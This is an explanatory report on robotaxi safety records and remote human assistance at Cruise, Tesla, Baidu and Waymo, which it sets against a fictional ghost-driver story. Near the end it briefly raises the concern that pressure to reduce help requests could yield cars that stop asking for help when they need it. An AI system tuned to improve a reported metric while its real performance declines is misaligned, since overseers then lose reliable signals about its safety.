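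After stopping, the Cruise robotaxi moved again because its software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and severely injured her. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

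The Nissan's driver started the chain of events, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software. The software had misread a situation before. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because it had estimated the bus's position from the shape of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Remaining stopped after a collision can also be wrong. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car stopped on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes.

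Cruise also failed to tell officials everything it knew. On 3 October its staff met city, state and federal officials and tried to show them the video. Poor internet connections disrupted playback in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging, though more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it did not see the full footage until ten days later. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

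In a January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM to investigate, blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and California's utilities commission $112,500.

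GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was probably not the only reason, but the suspension had kept Cruise from carrying paying passengers for more than a year while Waymo grew.

A single severe crash doesn't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 9 of the company's 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to police, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. They didn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they lacked comparable mileage data, and the crash counts are too small to rank the two companies.

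### Tesla

NHTSA's largest Tesla cases concern driver assistance in private cars. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software then called FSD Beta could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. That December it recalled more than 2 million because Autopilot, its simpler assistance system, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports of FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

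These cases show that FSD makes dangerous mistakes, but only driverless miles can show how often it would crash without a driver. With a person at the wheel, a crash happens only if the software errs and the person fails to correct it in time. Crashes that owners prevent don't appear in the data. Owners also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so more on easy roads. Supervised cars could therefore have a low crash rate even if their drivers often have to intervene. The rate could also be higher than it would otherwise be, because people who trust the software may stop watching the road.

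Tesla's robotaxi crash record is limited and hard to interpret. According to Understanding AI, the company reported two injury crashes in July 2025, when an employee rode in every car, and none from August to mid-March 2026. But it redacted almost all the important details in its reports, including the descriptions of what happened. Waymo's reports include descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders could work out who had hit whom.

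In July 2026 Tesla said its taxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident. By the two Austin benchmarks for human drivers, people would have had about 0.5 to 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers would have 14 to 33 injury crashes over 10 million miles, so that many driverless miles would be a meaningful test. Tesla's December total of 10 million miles can't serve as that test because it may include supervised driving.

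### Baidu

Baidu said Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026. That is enough for a comparison with human drivers, but Understanding AI reports that the Chinese government releases no public crash data. It quotes Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that censors remove the public's posts about automated cars crashing. Without crash records that outsiders can check, nobody can repeat for Wuhan the comparison Teoh and colleagues made for Phoenix. Mileage alone doesn't show whether Apollo Go is safer or more dangerous than local drivers.

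## Whether remote humans take over in emergencies

Crash rates don't measure how often remote staff helped the cars. In Chen's story, ghost drivers steer stranded cars remotely, but most remote staff at real robotaxi companies only respond to queries from the software.

The most detailed evidence about remote staff's work dates from early 2026, when US senator Edward Markey questioned seven American companies that develop self-driving cars and trucks. His office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and also published them in full. Aurora, the trucking company, has ruled out remote driving. Its trucks cannot accept remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone, including hackers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The companies withheld a good deal as confidential, and their letters are more useful on how the job works than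 on how safe it is.

### How a car gets help

Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a typical request in its letter to Markey. A car finds unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. The software stops the car safely and sends a request, with a proposed plan, to a centre in Las Vegas. An agent there looks through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage. The software checks the suggestion against what the car's sensors currently detect, and drives on only if the path is clear. If this doesn't work, the car stays where it is and Motional can send someone to it.

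Waymo's system is similar. A request goes to any available agent with the right certificate, who answers within seconds and then returns to a common pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. The software keeps control while it waits and, according to Waymo's letter, usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, where a fraction of a second makes little difference to a stationary car waiting for advice. Waymo gives a quarter of a second as the median time for a signal to travel one way between a car and its overseas staff. If those staff drove the cars, the video would take a quarter of a second to reach them and the steering command another quarter to return. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 14 metres in that time, not counting the human's reaction time. Markey's office cites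 research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

A remote driver also needs time to work out what is going on. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, estimates in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a person asked to take over in a sudden crisis may need 45 seconds or a minute. By his estimate, Chamal could not save cars by steering each for a few seconds.

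### Staffing and remote control at four companies

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, so they could have been helping at most one car in 43 at once. Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving. It has built one tool close to remote driving, for a car stuck in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

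Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, staff in Austin and Palo Alto can take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also nudge a car a short distance, change its destination or restart its systems. Tesla didn't tell Markey how many people do this job.

Electrek, a website that covers electric vehicles, describes three crashes in which a Tesla robotaxi got stuck and a remote employee took over and hit something. In one, the car drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, in January 2026, it hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but interventions that went well would never appear in a crash report. The crashes still show that remote driving can go wrong at low speed on an ordinary street.

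Apollo Go may be closer to Chen's fiction. Baidu demonstrated a remote driving service over 5G in 2020, and the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Apollo Go uses actual remote driving. Markey did not question Baidu, and no staffing figure for Apollo Go is as reliable as Waymo's. A reader's comment below Koopman's article repeats hearsay that Chinese companies now have more than ten cars per remote supervisor.

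Cruise's figures became public in November 2023, soon after its cars were off the road. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that one remote assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. The two staffing ratios are compatible because operations workers include people who clean, charge and retrieve cars. But 2 to 4 percent was higher than the "less than 1 percent" that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had given Reuters a year earlier, in an interview that Carrier Management carried.

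### Overseas staff

Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Waymo uses remote staff abroad. About half its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, up to 8,500 miles from the cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Outside contractors manage the agents there under Waymo's supervision. These agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and they train on recordings of real events before handling live requests.

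Like the company in Chen's story, Waymo has agents abroad, but they don't steer the cars, and they know the cars are real. Chen's overseas recruits handle the worst emergencies, whereas Waymo reserves collisions and dealings with the police for a senior team based entirely in the United States.

Markey's office objects that the Philippine agents lack US driving licences and have slower connections, with a median delay of 250 milliseconds compared with 150 for American centres. Waymo replies that distance matters much less than the route through the network. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to travel 8,500 miles through optical fibre, so distance probably explains more than half the difference. The extra tenth of a second is a minor problem for advice that takes several seconds anyway.

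Wrong advice from remote assistants is a bigger problem. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Koopman describes a San Francisco case in which an assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle crossing on green. Koopman argues that anyone whose input can cause a crash is in some sense a driver, whatever the company calls the job.

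All seven companies say their software would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less plausible when the software requests help because it can't determine something, such as whether a light is red, since it then has no reliable way to check the answer.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's traffic emergency line began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars that had stalled in the road, according to Liu and Chen (2026) in China Daily. A traffic officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, Reuters (2026) reported. Some had stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026).

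One stranded passenger, a man surnamed Lu, sat in his car on Wuhan's Third Ring Road as lorries sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the car's emergency calls repeatedly disconnected. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who waited ten minutes, pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and said he could get out. The doors did open, but some people were reluctant to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

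The police notice says local authorities and Apollo Go staff got everyone out, and reports no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from a hundred days later, says trapped passengers had to rely on the traffic police in the end. It also reports that several vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

Police initially blamed a "system failure". Neither Baidu nor the government had published the details by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still hadn't. The cars most likely lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a rule to stop where they were. 凤凰网科技 gives this as the cause. A lost connection would also explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time in different places.

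If so, ghost drivers could not have helped, because their video and steering commands would have needed the same connection. A safer design would let each car leave the traffic lane by itself, which Waymo says its cars can do when they lose contact with staff. China's draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require the software to manage without remote help when communications are unreliable.

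The stoppage also held up Baidu's competitors. In April the authorities stopped issuing permits, so companies couldn't add cars, start new trials or enter more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and had gradually begun to issue permits again by late July. One of the first went to Momenta, a Baidu rival, for trials in Shenzhen.

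Baidu's own service took longer to return. By 3 August people could again book rides in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In early September the service was still limited to the outskirts, and some users in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a car.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but as an early precaution Waymo had also programmed its cars to ask a human for confirmation in some cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The late replies added to the congestion.

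The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported, in its account of a city hearing the following March, that more than 1,500 Waymos had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That figure probably counts stops rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars in the area even nine months later. The SFCTA also reported that someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, and that Waymos delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

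The backlog was certainly part of the cause, since Waymo admitted it against its own interest, but how large a part is harder to say. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, and each request had taken an agent 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. Waymo may have had fewer agents in December, and many requests came at once, but something else probably made the delays worse. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the mobile phone network was also down. Traffic was jammed too, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who help one car at a time, in the order of the requests, may answer a car that can't move until the one in front does.

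Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is slight, because the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of the software.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' requests for remote help. It began sending them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, the company would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

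### How many ghost drivers a city would need

Chen's drivers have six minutes to save more than a hundred cars. If steering one car to safety takes two minutes, each ghost driver can save three cars, so 100 cars need 34 drivers, all at their desks when the alarm sounds. If each driver needs Koopman's minute to understand every new scene, a rescue takes three minutes, each driver can save only two cars, and 100 cars need 50 drivers.

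Two minutes is also optimistic. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car would travel only a third of a mile in that time, which may not be enough to reach high ground. Driving faster would make the connection delay more dangerous.

At Waymo's February staffing levels, two or three agents would have covered 100 cars. Keeping 34 ready would take about 15 times as many people, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day. A company could share a pool of drivers between cities, since a tsunami is unlikely to hit them all at once. But a fleet of 1,200 cars, like the one around San Francisco, would need 400 drivers within seconds, almost six times the number of agents Waymo had on duty worldwide.

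The remote drivers would also need a working network. A tsunami or earthquake can bring down power lines and phone masts, and people calling their families can overload what remains. Chen's drivers keep their video and steering throughout the rescue, which is probably its least realistic part.

One dispatcher could do more by changing every car's destination at once and leaving the driving to the software. Waymo did something similar during the power cut, when it directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This works only if the software can still drive in the emergency, which it can't in Chen's story.

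### Will robotaxis always need people?

In response to the Cruise revelations, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that cars like Cruise's were only semi-autonomous. He called this "remotely-assisted" driving and considered it basically driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. Cruise had more support staff than vehicles, and Marcus doubted that the arrangement would save money.

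Waymo's numbers weaken this argument. A driver-assistance system needs one attentive person per car at all times, whereas Waymo has one remote agent for every 43 cars. An Understanding AI excerpt, republished by Human Progress as *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet*, called the number of agents "surprisingly small" and important for Waymo's commercial prospects. But Marcus also complained that nobody could judge these cars without data on remote help, and he still has a point, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

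California's records only partly show how often remote staff step in for Waymo. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars made a stop at which remote staff helped them once every 206 miles on average, or about 1,760 times a day in the state. That is rare enough for a taxi business. The rate can't be compared directly with Cruise's figure of once every 2.5 to 5 miles, which probably included brief requests from cars that were still moving.

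Koopman writes that software will keep encountering situations it hasn't learned to handle, and that some will leave a car stranded until a person helps. His argument applies however often cars need help. He expects robotaxis to need people throughout this decade and probably the next. Companies must therefore be able to bring in extra staff quickly during a power cut or an earthquake, when many cars need help at once. When Reuters asked Vogt in 2022 whether Cruise would ever remove its remote staff, he said he didn't know why he would want to.

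The companies mainly reply that their vehicles need remote help less often than they used to. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and 6 percent now. That is good evidence that its software got better at passing obstacles, but a drop in one kind of request's share doesn't show that total requests fell.

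Koopman adds that a company under pressure to reduce requests for help may end up with cars that don't request it when they should. Waymo's cars now request help less often at dark traffic lights. If they cross those junctions safely, the change has simply removed a bottleneck, but the driving will get worse while the request rate looks better if they sometimes misjudge them. Large power cuts are so rare that this could take years to show up in Waymo's crash statistics.
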